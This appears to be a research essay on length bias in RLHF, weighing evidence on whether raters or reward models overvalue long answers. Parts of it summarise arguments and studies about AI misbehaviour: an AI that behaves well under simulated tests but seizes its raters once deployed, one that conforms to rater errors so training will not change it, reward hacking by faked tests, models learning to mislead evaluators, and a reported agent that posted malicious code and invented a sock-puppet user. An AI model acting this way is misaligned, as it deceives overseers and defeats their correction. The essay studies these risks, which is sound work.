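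The length weight is a very simple theory of this kind. In the invented figures for Jupiter, matching the raters' 60% reduced the average loss to 0.67, and modelling more of their psychology can reduce it further. The example can be extended to many similar prompts, each with a concise answer and a padded one. On half of them, the raters already know the answer, and 45% choose the padded version, just as they would on reflection. On the other half, they don't know the answer, mistake length for thoroughness, and choose the padded version 75% of the time. A reward model with a single length weight predicts 60% throughout, and its loss stays at 0.67. A reward model that also learns which questions raters find hard can predict 45% and 75%, for a loss of 0.63. This second model has no length bias on the easy questions, but it favours padding more strongly than the first on the hard ones, where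 readers most need help.

An answer about Jupiter that runs forty words too long is harmless, and Yudkowsky doesn't discuss length. His claim in point 20 is also conditional. He says that an AI would kill its human raters if it perfectly learned and perfectly maximised their ratings. In point 16 of the same list, he denies that training on an exact target reliably produces an AI that pursues that target. His example is evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but produced humans who use contraception. Applying point 20 to the AIs that training actually produces therefore requires a further argument.

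### From the ratings to the rating process

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Wentworth and Tyre, 2023) presents such an argument as a dialogue. Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes that the error is slight. He says an approximate reward would be fine if it were roughly right everywhere, but in many situations people's ratings are nowhere near what they want. For example, someone who spends 95% of a day at a theme park standing in line may remember the lines as 30% of it, and will rate the day based on that memory.

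Tyre gives a counterexample that resembles length bias. When he was 20, he started counting the pages he read each day and drifted towards light books he could finish quickly. His measure failed on ordinary books. Length bias is mostly similar, since the chatbot pads ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Tyre grants that the dangerous failures are those where a measure diverges wildly from the truth in situations nobody anticipated.

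Wentworth's main argument rests on the difference between having a concept and being aimed at it. He guesses that an AI would form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels. (Yudkowsky, as Wentworth reads him, would doubt this.) Wentworth still expects training on ratings to aim the AI at its own concept of the rating process, because pursuing the ratings earns more reward wherever they differ from the real aim during training. This is a failure of concept attachment, but its cause doesn't depend on which feature is easier to learn.

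Suppose one policy gives the answer people would endorse on reflection and another gives whatever answer the raters choose. On the Jupiter question, the raters prefer the second policy's padded answer 60% of the time. On the email to the professor, both policies may write the same thing and earn the same reward. If the reward model is accurate, the second policy earns more reward on every prompt where the two differ, though the effect on training may be weak if raters seldom err.

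The AI's behaviour then depends on what it takes the rating process to be. Wentworth imagines an AI that locks the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button for them, or one that takes over the rating software and fills its database with thumbs-up. Tyre objects that training would surely punish this. Wentworth replies that an AI with a good model of its training would know when it was in a simulated test. It could reason that the real raters were watching and would mark it down, so it would leave the simulated people alone, and training would reinforce that reasoning. Once the AI was deployed, the same reasoning would favour seizing the raters. The AI wouldn't need to plan to deceive anyone, or even care what happens after the current task.

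Wentworth says the problem would roughly go away if the raters knew everything, because ratings and human happiness would then never differ in training, so training would favour neither as the AI's aim. But an AI aimed at the ratings could still behave differently after training. Perfect labels would therefore remove the reward for padding responses without settling what the AI was aimed at. Tyre suggests a weaker condition, that the raters know at least everything the AI knows. Wentworth thinks this might be enough to make ratings non-lethal, but with that much access to the AI's internals, he would rather aim it directly at the right concept than train it on ratings.

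### A model of the rater or a habit of writing more

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training on human ratings, drew a related distinction in a 2015 post called *Two Kinds of Generalization*. A system trained on human judgements might learn to predict what a human would say, or it might learn to judge as the human does. Both kinds of system give the same answers to most questions, but they differ where the human would be fooled, because a predictor repeats the human's mistake even if the network has the information to avoid it.

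Many machine learning researchers seem to expect a model to learn the better rule, "answer as well as you can", because they think it is simpler than "work out what this person would say". Christiano proposed a test of this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. One participant in the discussion of the proposal put the chance of a negative result above 80%. That estimate partly reflects how strict the test could be, since one standard discussed would require answers to reflect everything the system knows.

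For length bias, the distinction depends on why raters choose long answers. If they want thoroughness and use length as a rough sign of it, a network that applied their standard and could check for thoroughness better than they can would stop rewarding padding. If they like length for its own sake, a network that applied their standard would keep the bias.

A chatbot that pads its answers may have learned neither. "Longer scores higher" can describe a network that represents nothing about raters, and has only a positive weight on length or a tendency to add another bullet point. Yudkowsky and Wentworth have something richer in mind, a representation of who is judging and what they will miss. The length of an answer can't show which of these produced it, but the possibilities separate when the reader and the grader want different things and the policy knows it. One would expect roughly this:

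| What the policy learned | Reader wants one word, grader likes long answers | Reader wants detail, grader marks down long answers |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of writing more | Long | Long |
| To aim at what the grader will choose | Long | Short |
| To aim at a good answer | Short | Long |

A tester would need both situations, because two of the three policies look the same in either one alone. Mentioning the grader's tastes in the prompt may also act as an instruction about how to write. Teaching the policy about the grader in a separate round of training, and leaving the grader out of the prompt, would be cleaner.

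Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking. Reward hacking means taking actions that the designers didn't intend but that earn high reward. Reward seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by steering its boat in circles, which earned points, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A coding model can seek reward without hacking it if it considers faking a test result, expects a grader to catch the fake, and does the work properly instead.

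A wordy chatbot looks more like the boat, at least until someone shows that it reasons about graders. A concise chatbot could still be a reward seeker if it keeps its answers short because it predicts that the grader will dislike padding. Developers who removed the length bias might therefore have changed the chatbot's prediction of what the grader prefers without changing its aim.

The evidence on reward models better fits the view that they learn a surface habit. A reward model that predicted its raters well would predict that they tire of filler, and would estimate their taste for jargon more accurately than the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Padding that the raters would reject is a sign that the network predicts them badly. Yudkowsky's point applies better to a stronger reward model, which would stop rewarding the crude excesses but still reproduce the mistakes that its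 raters make.

Policies may be further along, in the middle row of the table. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said in a Toronto lecture in November 2026 that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. He was talking about safety tests, though, not the length of answers.

### Whether training gets that far

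Tyre's own reply to Wentworth is that early in training an AI has no detailed model of how people produce its ratings, so it would pick up simpler motives first, such as not hurting people. By the time it could model the raters, it might have reason to protect the motives it already had. Tyre extends this argument to a scenario he calls bizarre, in which the AI predicts the raters' errors and conforms to them so that training won't change it.

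Wentworth answers that simple urges work only in familiar situations. He thinks an AI is general roughly to the extent that it models the world, searches for plans, and uses some concept as the target of the search. Tyre isn't so sure, because GPT-4 is fairly general and looks to him more like a set of overlapping rules of thumb. But he recognizes that his hope depends on the AI generalizing far enough to get from separate lessons about knives and guns to a broad respect for people's bodies, but not so far that it reaches "whatever the raters would mark up". He eventually accepts Wentworth's argument as a good guess about very capable systems, though he expects reality to be stranger.

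Length is an awkward case for Tyre's reply. Simple motives may well come first, but length is about as simple as a feature can be, so "write more" could become an early habit as easily as "answer the question". That habit would be wrong, but it would give the policy no reason to deceive anybody.

Simplicia, the optimist in Zack M. Davis's dialogue, objects that "perfectly learn" and "perfectly maximize" describe a limit that no actual training run has reached. Real training starts from a model of human text, and the drift penalty keeps the policy fairly close to it. GPT-4 will suggest bribing the raters if asked how to get good ratings, but Simplicia sees no sign of chatbots trying it. She also cites *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which raters liked the summaries more as the researchers relaxed the drift penalty, then less as they relaxed it further, so developers could stop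 in time.

Doomimir, her opponent, answers that bribes and threats from a chatbot wouldn't work on raters anyway. The tricks that do work are hard to notice, as when the raters share a false belief or never check a citation. His better objection is that the summary experiment she cites used human ratings to measure quality, so it couldn't reveal where the ratings themselves were wrong.

This applies to length. If people who overvalue long answers also evaluate the finished chatbot, their labeling error will look like an improvement. The drift penalty may not help much either, because a few true sentences about Jupiter's diameter are ordinary text, unlike an offer of money. Simplicia is right that practical training stops well short of the limit, but while that is a good reason to doubt the mechanical suits, it gives little reason to expect a one-word answer about Jupiter.

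Turner, who argued that reward shapes a policy without defining its goal, has criticised several neighbouring points on Yudkowsky's list on similar grounds. He thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to want reward to describe accurately what people value. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifting the paws isn't the trainer's goal, but rewarding it helps the dog learn to stand. Ratings that misdescribe human values could likewise produce good values, depending on what they reinforce inside the network.

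Turner agrees that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably care about people, but he adds that nobody knows how to make one care about its reward either. If an AI comes to value something early in training, he expects it to steer its later training to preserve that value. Tyre suggests something similar.

I think the dog example leaves a gap in this argument. The trainer rewards the wrong behaviour on purpose and stops once the dog can stand, whereas raters don't choose to overvalue length and nobody tells them when to stop. Even if a flawed reward doesn't produce a flawed goal, it may still shape the policy's behaviour, as it apparently does when a chatbot pads its answers. People may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. One commenter on the Wentworth–Tyre dialogue finds Turner's arguments sensible for training like ChatGPT's, but much less so for systems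 that are better at finding new strategies.

### Evidence that policies exploit raters' mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct, then compared the verdicts with the right answers. One task used questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset, and the other used programming problems from the APPS dataset. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs as correct rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs. This looks like just what Wentworth predicted, in ordinary training with real people.

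In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut each story off after 482 tokens, so for most questions the policy wasn't given the passage it needed. The reward model scored the answers without being given any of the story. A policy in this position can learn to sound right but not to be right more often. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original version, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and argued for it whatever the question was.

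They then gave both networks enough of the story, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but didn't fall as the reward rose. So the cut-off stories alone may not explain the original result.

Wen and colleagues replied that many companies also cut texts short to save computing power, and that real raters don't have time to read long documents. The second point is fair, since Yudkowsky and Wentworth are worried about raters who can't check an answer. But if the policy can't see the story either, it has no better answer to hide from them. Chandna and colleagues tested their repairs on only one version of the story task and didn't repeat the study with human judges. The programming result is stronger. The code cut off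 about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. The risk is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it from standard training on raters' judgements is rather thin.

Even the original result wouldn't have shown that the policy modelled its judges. It could have learned that confident arguments with quotations score well, just as a chatbot learns that bullet points do.

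Christiano now describes the danger in much stronger terms. At the Hinton Lectures, the Toronto series where he made his remark about evaluators, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described RLHF as a temporary band-aid because it rewards an AI for high scores and doesn't teach it to genuinely help people. Christiano's example was a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code, then invented another user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. The agent was plainly using some model of what would persuade a person, which nobody has shown for length bias. But the maintainer was an obstacle to the agent's task and wasn't rating it, so the incident doesn't establish that errors in human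 ratings were the cause.

In an interview a few days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Raters who stopped overvaluing length would be an example of better graders.

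## Do human raters reward length for its own sake?

The share of length bias due to label error depends on the weight raters give to length (b) and the weight they would give it on reflection (b\*).

People who say that raters like long answers may mean that longer answers win more often, that they beat shorter answers that are otherwise equally good, or that raters would change their choice if they thought about it. Only the last would make the labels flawed. On the Jupiter question, a rater who chose the longer answer because they wanted the planet's diameter made no mistake, but one who chose it because they assumed longer meant more thorough probably did.

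### Longer answers usually win, by a little

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is a public collection of about 169,000 pairs of chatbot replies, labeled to show which one a person preferred. Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that the chosen texts average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. These counts seem to cover whole conversations, because each entry repeats the earlier dialogue before the final reply. The repeated dialogue is the same in both texts, so it doesn't affect the gap of 16 characters, or about three words. But that gap is a larger share of the final reply than the two averages suggest.

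The gap is wider among pairs that people judged for helpfulness alone. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 of these pairs from the same collection, leaving out the longest. Chosen replies averaged 142 words and rejected ones 130. The overall gap may be smaller because the full collection also includes pairs that people judged for harmlessness, where a brief refusal may often win. Even in the helpfulness sample, the standard deviation within each group was more than 80 words, so length alone would be a poor guide to which reply people chose.

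Hu and colleagues found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 popular preference datasets, which they attribute to bias in human labelling. The datasets are weak evidence for that explanation. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in one, another pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and a third takes its labels from a reward model, so some of the pattern comes from machines. Some of it is also counted twice, because two of the datasets are cleaned versions of the same source and others are mixtures of existing collections. The comparison also doesn't control for quality, and neither do Singhal and colleagues' figures on how often the longer answer wins, which the next section discusses.

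Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) has data from people using a chat application for their own purposes. The application sometimes interrupted a conversation to show two answers from unnamed models and asked which was better. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (Users could also declare a tie.)

These win rates reflect a small effect per word, since 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words. Ignoring ties, they correspond to score gaps of about 1.4 and 0.7, or less than 0.01 for every ten words, compared with the b of 0.1 in the invented Jupiter example. A fixed weight per ten words can only be right for answers of similar length, because forty extra words change a one-word answer far more than a long one. Most of the better studies measure length by its logarithm or by the proportional difference between two answers.

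### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Raters may prefer a longer answer because a better model wrote it. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing answers to the same prompt and adjusting for which model wrote each one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) did this with PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023 from 1,396 people living in 35 countries. Participants first said how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, including being factual, well written, safe and creative. They weren't asked about length.

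Participants then held up to seven conversations each. At the start of a conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated responses. Chen and colleagues computed twelve features of each response from its text and fitted the ratings with

rating = conversation + model + position on screen + Σ (weight × feature)

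The conversation term gives each conversation its own baseline, so the weights depend only on how the same person rated different answers to the same prompt. The model term keeps length from looking more popular than it is when a capable model also writes long answers.

Length had the largest weight of the twelve features. An answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered the rating by 2.14 points. The effect of length is reliable but not huge. In a typical conversation, a participant's highest and lowest ratings were 52 points apart, so one standard deviation of length shifts a rating by about a tenth of that range.

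Later in each conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model, and the weight on length fell from 5.56 points to 1.84. Two answers from one model probably differ less in quality than answers from different models, so some of the 5.56 points may have reflected quality that the model term missed. Follow-up questions may also call for less elaboration than opening ones. Either way, 1.84 is probably closer to b.

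LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) made a similar adjustment on a larger stage. LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranked models with the Bradley-Terry formula, and LMSYS added terms for style:

log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + 0.249 × length difference + smaller terms for formatting

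The length difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that its weight can be compared with the others. Counted in words instead of tokens, the difference before rescaling is 0.95 between the padded and concise answers about Jupiter, and 0.04 between a 540-word answer and a 500-word one. If one unit after rescaling is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth.

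The formula gives each model one strength for all its answers, though. If a model sometimes works through a problem step by step, and is right more often when it does, the formula attributes the effect of the better reasoning to length. LMSYS itself gives this example and says randomised trials are needed. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later extension covering the emotional tone of answers, has the same limitation.

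### When the extra words say something

The typical answer in PRISM had only 57 words, so another sentence can easily add something a person wants. A cap on output also cut off 12.9% of responses mid-sentence. Chen and colleagues included a measure of such defects among their features, but adjusting fully for a missing ending is hard.

Participants' written comments suggest that many of them found the answers too short. In an automated search of the comments, Chen and colleagues found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% had asked for shorter ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the search missed most of the requests an independent coder found. Length also carried more weight for longer prompts and controversial topics, where there is usually more to say. Participants therefore seem to have wanted more content rather than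 length for its own sake.

Hu and colleagues divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers whatever makes an answer acceptable regardless of its length, such as being correct, consistent and free of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much varied content a text contains, given the prompt. They find that information mass rises with word count, and argue that this is the main way length affects preferences.

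If they are right, much of the apparent weight on length is a weight on information, and b\* would include some of that weight too. But entropy doesn't measure whether information is useful, so including Jupiter's diameter in a response adds to its information mass even if nobody wanted to know it.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 human raters from the technology industry who knew about language models. The raters compared GPT-4's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers, also written by GPT-4. Answers written under an instruction to be concise won 10.8% of comparisons, and detailed ones won 61.6%. Hu and colleagues then replaced the references with answers in the same length band as the answers being judged, such as 200 to 400 words. The detailed answers' win rate fell to 56.0%, which removed about half of their lead over 50%. The concise answers' win rate rose to 29.6%. They may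 have kept losing because the shortest band ran from 0 to 200 words and its references averaged 146, so a very short answer could still be compared with a much longer one.

GPT-4 had left content out of the concise answers here, so the raters weren't reacting to empty words. They may have marked the concise answers down for what was missing. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred the concise answers 16.0% of the time, and the human raters preferred them even less often.

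*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) suggests the opposite. It adjusts an automatic judge's verdicts to estimate what they would be if both answers were equally long. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, so the unadjusted judge had apparently favoured length more than Arena's voters did. Hu and colleagues object that the adjustment goes too far, because it gives the concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, while people gave them 10.8%. Both findings could be right, since a correction that improves the ranking of models may still misjudge answers that are deliberately short. But a closer match to human votes can't show whether the voters were right.

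A better experiment would vary padding and content separately. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did so with AI judges. In one test, the longer answer expanded the shorter one without improving it. In the other, the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off. A judge that chose on length alone would pick the longer answer in both tests. Three of the four judges favoured the expanded answers, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44, where zero means no preference. The fourth, a Claude model, slightly disfavoured them, at −0.12. All four chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. A judge can evidently recognise completeness and still favour padding, and some human raters probably do the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs come closest to such a test on people, and the next section compares those human judgements with reward model scores.

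### Lists and headings

Formatted answers also tend to be long, so a study that leaves out one feature can attribute its effect to the other. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, lists had a weight of 0.111. Controlling for length as well reduced this to 0.031, and the weights on headings and bold text were smaller still. In PRISM, lists and headings still had a modest weight after Chen and colleagues controlled for length.

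Participants in PRISM tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. They tended to see answers with lists and headings as more helpful and more creative.

Raters have better reason to reward formatting than padding. Formatting adds little reading time and makes it easier to find a particular step or compare options. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 often returned answers without the markup that the application turned into headings and bullets. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. The missing markup didn't make o3's answers less accurate, but it may have made them harder to use, which is a legitimate reason to rate them lower.

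How much raters should favour lists surely depends on the request. A list suits a recipe but would be odd in a letter of condolence or an answer that needs only one word. Some of the annotators who favoured lists in the data Bharadwaj and colleagues studied may therefore have been mistaken, but we can't tell how many from their choices alone.

### Which choices would raters take back?

The best evidence of a mistake comes from an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and judged how likely the answer was to be right. In the part that varied length, 179 people saw explanations at three lengths, combined with three levels of expressed confidence. The questions were multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, and most participants had no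 expertise in the exam subjects.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, though the answers were no more accurate. The extra text also didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who learned this would presumably stop treating length as a sign of accuracy, and they might take back any choices they had based on it.

However, participants weren't choosing between answers. A rater could prefer a longer explanation because it taught them something worthwhile, and still be overconfident that it was correct. The experiment shows how a label could be wrong, but it doesn't measure how many labels are.

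*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a different task. Its 28 participants tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study compared having an explanation with having none, so it offers little direct evidence about length.

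In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had raters judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. Few people who noticed the errors would defend that ranking on reflection, but the raters may have missed them, in which case only the short answers had a visible flaw.

PRISM is harder to interpret on this point. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names in an answer had almost no relation to that perception. They may have mistaken length for accuracy, or they may have responded to the greater total amount of information that longer answers usually contain. The survey put "factual and informative" in a single item, so participants could not report that an answer was informative but wrong.

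#### How raters read

De Langis and colleagues tracked how raters read by blurring the text and having them reveal it with the mouse. Three raters judged each of the 1,000 pairs of answers. They often decided before finishing, and mostly skipped words near the ends of answers. They skipped about 22 words of the average rejected answer and 16 of the average chosen one. Reading with a mouse is slow and may encourage skipping, but paid raters are often in a hurry anyway.

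A rater who hasn't read the end of an answer can't be rewarding what is written there, but can still see how long the answer is. Skipping the end also saves the rater the time it takes to read padding, while a user looking for one fact may have to read the whole answer. Raters could therefore overvalue length without particularly liking long answers, just because they don't spend time reading the extra text.

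Scale AI's users also preferred answers that took longer to load, even after the company adjusted for length and formatting. Waiting has no value to the reader, but Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of deeper thought. It warns that something else could explain the result, such as slower answers being better in ways the adjustment missed. If users did take delay as a sign of thought, they were rewarding apparent effort, and they may reward length for the same reason.

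#### What people say they want

In PRISM, the weight participants gave to length was related to their stated wishes about it, which one might not expect if their taste for length were an unnoticed error. For each participant, Chen and colleagues took the share of conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones, leaving out the conversation whose ratings they were analysing. The weight on length was 6.16 points lower at a score of 1 than at a score of 0. The average weight was 5.56, so someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would be expected to give length roughly no weight. People's relative priorities among the seven surveyed qualities didn't predict their weight on length.

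This is an extrapolation, because hardly anyone complained that consistently, and the estimate depends heavily on the larger group who wanted more detail. When Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, the reduction was 3.50 points, which would leave even the most persistent complainer rewarding length a little. Comments made in the same conversation, after the ratings, showed no detectable relation to length, which is odd if comments and ratings express the same taste. Still, many people seem to know roughly how much they like long answers and to rate accordingly, which makes them less likely to disown most of those choices.

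People also differ in how long they want answers to be. The weight on length averaged 0.23 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.17 (in units that adjust for how widely each person spreads their ratings). If the weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. A chatbot trained on everyone's combined ratings would be too wordy for those people even if no rater had made a mistake.

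It isn't obvious how to get closer to b\* by asking for more careful judgements. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers chose which of two answers they preferred, they matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. Scoring answers against a checklist matched it only 54.2% of the time, even though it seems more reflective and took more than twice as long. If the better answers were also longer, a preference for length would have helped the direct comparisons match the intended order. Yang and colleagues note that raters can agree with each other because they rely on the same surface cues, so high agreement wouldn't rule this out.

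A more direct method would be to tell raters which statements were false and which parts added nothing, then show them their choices again and count how many they reversed. The reversals would estimate b − b\* without anyone first having to decide how long a good answer is.

### How much of the preference is legitimate

When answers are short, raters probably prefer longer ones mostly because they want the extra detail. People in PRISM rated paragraphs of about 57 words. More of them asked for detail than for brevity, and those who wanted brevity rewarded length less. Hu and colleagues' raters had good reason to prefer the fuller answers in many cases. At most part of the 5.56 points, and of Arena's 0.249, is label error.

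The case that raters reward length for its own sake is weaker when they can't check what they are reading. Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't answer the exam questions, and they treated length as evidence that an answer was correct. They resemble the invented raters who chose padding 75% of the time on questions they found hard. On the Jupiter question, where everyone can see that both answers are correct, a preference for the padded one is more likely to reflect taste.

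Length itself probably matters too. Extra words often add information to a short answer, but they can't keep doing so indefinitely. With GPT-4 as the judge, Hu and colleagues found that answers of about 700 words beat the standard reference 71% of the time, while answers of about 900 words beat it 67% of the time. Human raters may stop favoring longer answers at a shorter or longer length than GPT-4 does, depending on how much they skip.

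Raters can therefore be right to prefer the longer of two short answers, but a reward model can still go wrong if it gives length the same weight in much longer answers, such as the one about Jupiter with 400 extra words.

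## Do reward models weigh length more than their labels do?

A reward model can also err on answers of ordinary length if it gives length more weight than its labels do. In that case g exceeds b, and some of the bias is fitting error. In the one well-studied dataset of human comparisons, the reward model probably relied on length somewhat more than the labels justified. A later study found a much larger gap between reward models and people, but those reward models were trained mostly on labels from other AI models.

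### Three datasets and three kinds of label

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three public datasets, starting each from a 7-billion-parameter Llama language model. The first, WebGPT, has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged two long answers to the same question. The second, Stack, has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes is labeled better. People cast those votes, but nobody asked them to compare the two answers. The third, RLCD, has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and a language model wrote the two replies in each pair under different instructions. For example, one reply might follow an instruction to be unhelpful, and it is labeled worse without anyone reading either reply.

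For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues counted how often the label favoured the longer answer and how often the reward model predicted the label on new pairs. They also calculated the correlation between length and reward within sets of eight answers to the same prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that reward rose in an exact linear relation with length, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

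| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Labels favouring the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People comparing two answers | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Instructions to the model that wrote the replies | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, the reward model appears to weigh length more than its labels do. People chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues describe all three datasets as only slightly imbalanced and attribute most of the length bias to the reward models.

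The networks did not always favour longer answers, though. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on labels for harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. They suggest that this is because short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless. In this case at least, the direction of the bias came from the labels, but the result does not show whether the networks exaggerated it.

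### How high should the correlation be?

The 55.7% and the 0.72 measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the reward model overweighted length. A reward model that could detect only an answer's length would do best on WebGPT's labels by giving the longer answer a slight advantage and predicting that it will win about 56% of the time. That prediction would match the labels, but the correlation between reward and length could still be 1, because nothing else would affect the score. A high correlation may just mean that the model has learned little else that predicts the labels, which was evidently true of the WebGPT model, since its accuracy was only 61.5%.

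A rough calculation, which does not come from Singhal and colleagues, gives the correlation we should expect from a reward model that doesn't exaggerate. Suppose the model is calibrated, which means that when it gives an answer a 60% chance of winning, the answer wins 60% of the time. If the gaps between scores are small, the Bradley-Terry formula is close to a straight line:

P(rater picks A over B) ≈ 0.5 + (r(A) − r(B)) / 4

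The model's accuracy then exceeds 50% by a quarter of the average size of the gap. The longer answer's win rate exceeds 50% by a quarter of the average gap in the longer answer's favour, where a gap counts as negative if the shorter answer scores higher. If the gaps in score and length together follow a two-variable bell curve centred on zero, dividing the second excess by the first gives the correlation:

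expected correlation ≈ (agreement − 0.5) / (accuracy − 0.5)

Agreement here is the share of labels that favour the longer answer. The result is 0.50 for WebGPT (0.057 / 0.115), 0.48 for Stack and 0.44 for RLCD.

The measured correlations were higher than these by 0.22, 0.07 and 0.23. But the straight line is a poor approximation for RLCD, where an accuracy of 80% implies some large gaps. A full S-shaped curve gives expected correlations of about 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49, which reduces the excess to 0.04 for Stack and 0.18 for RLCD. So a calibrated model would have shown most of the correlation in every dataset, and nearly all of it in Stack.

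The WebGPT excess is the most interesting because people made those labels. A calibrated model with the same accuracy would reach a correlation of 0.72 if raters had chosen the longer answer about 58% of the time. They actually chose it 55.7% of the time, so the model's lean towards length was nearly one and a half times what the labels supported. The exaggeration is noticeable, but much smaller than one might guess from comparing 55.7% with 0.72.

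Even this estimate may be too high. The agreement and accuracy figures come from pairs in the dataset, while the correlation comes from sets of eight answers to one prompt. If one model wrote all eight, they probably differed less in quality than the answers in the dataset's pairs did. Length would then account for more of the variation in their scores, which would raise the correlation without any increase in g. Lamparth and colleagues make a similar point formally, defining a reward model's reliance on a feature as the feature's coefficient in the best linear approximation to the reward over a particular set of test answers. The same reward model can therefore have a different length weight on a different set.

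Sampling error is a smaller worry. Singhal and colleagues measured accuracy on about 1,600 WebGPT pairs, so the figure could easily be off by two points. If the true accuracy were 59%, the expected correlation would be 0.63, still below 0.72.

Other errors could go in the opposite direction. The 55.7% includes pairs in which the longer answer won because it was better, so even a calibrated model could have g above b if it used length as a clue to quality. Correlation also ignores the scale of the scores, so a model that doubled every score would double its length weight without changing the correlation. The excess correlation is therefore a sign that the model overused length as a predictor, but it doesn't measure g − b.

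### Confident mistakes

Singhal and colleagues also examined which pairs the reward models got wrong. They trained each model for five passes through its data and recorded how far the answer chosen in the label outscored the rejected one. They called the average of this margin from the second pass onwards the model's confidence. A negative value means that the model scored the rejected answer higher on average. Most pairs stayed near zero, so the models never learned to score either answer clearly higher.

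When they sorted the pairs by confidence, the share in which raters had chosen the longer answer rose steadily from the most negative values (confidently wrong) to the most positive (confidently right). Raters had usually chosen the longer answer when a model was confidently right, but had chosen the shorter one in the overwhelming majority of cases when it was confidently wrong. A typical confident mistake would be to score the padded answer about Jupiter far above the concise one that a rater had chosen.

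Singhal and colleagues think the models may rely too much on a small set of easy pairs that length alone can predict. This fits the argument that length is an easy feature to learn. But a calibrated model could make the same kind of mistake. If length is among its best clues, most of its confident predictions will favour longer answers, and the ones that fail will be on pairs where the label favours the shorter answer.

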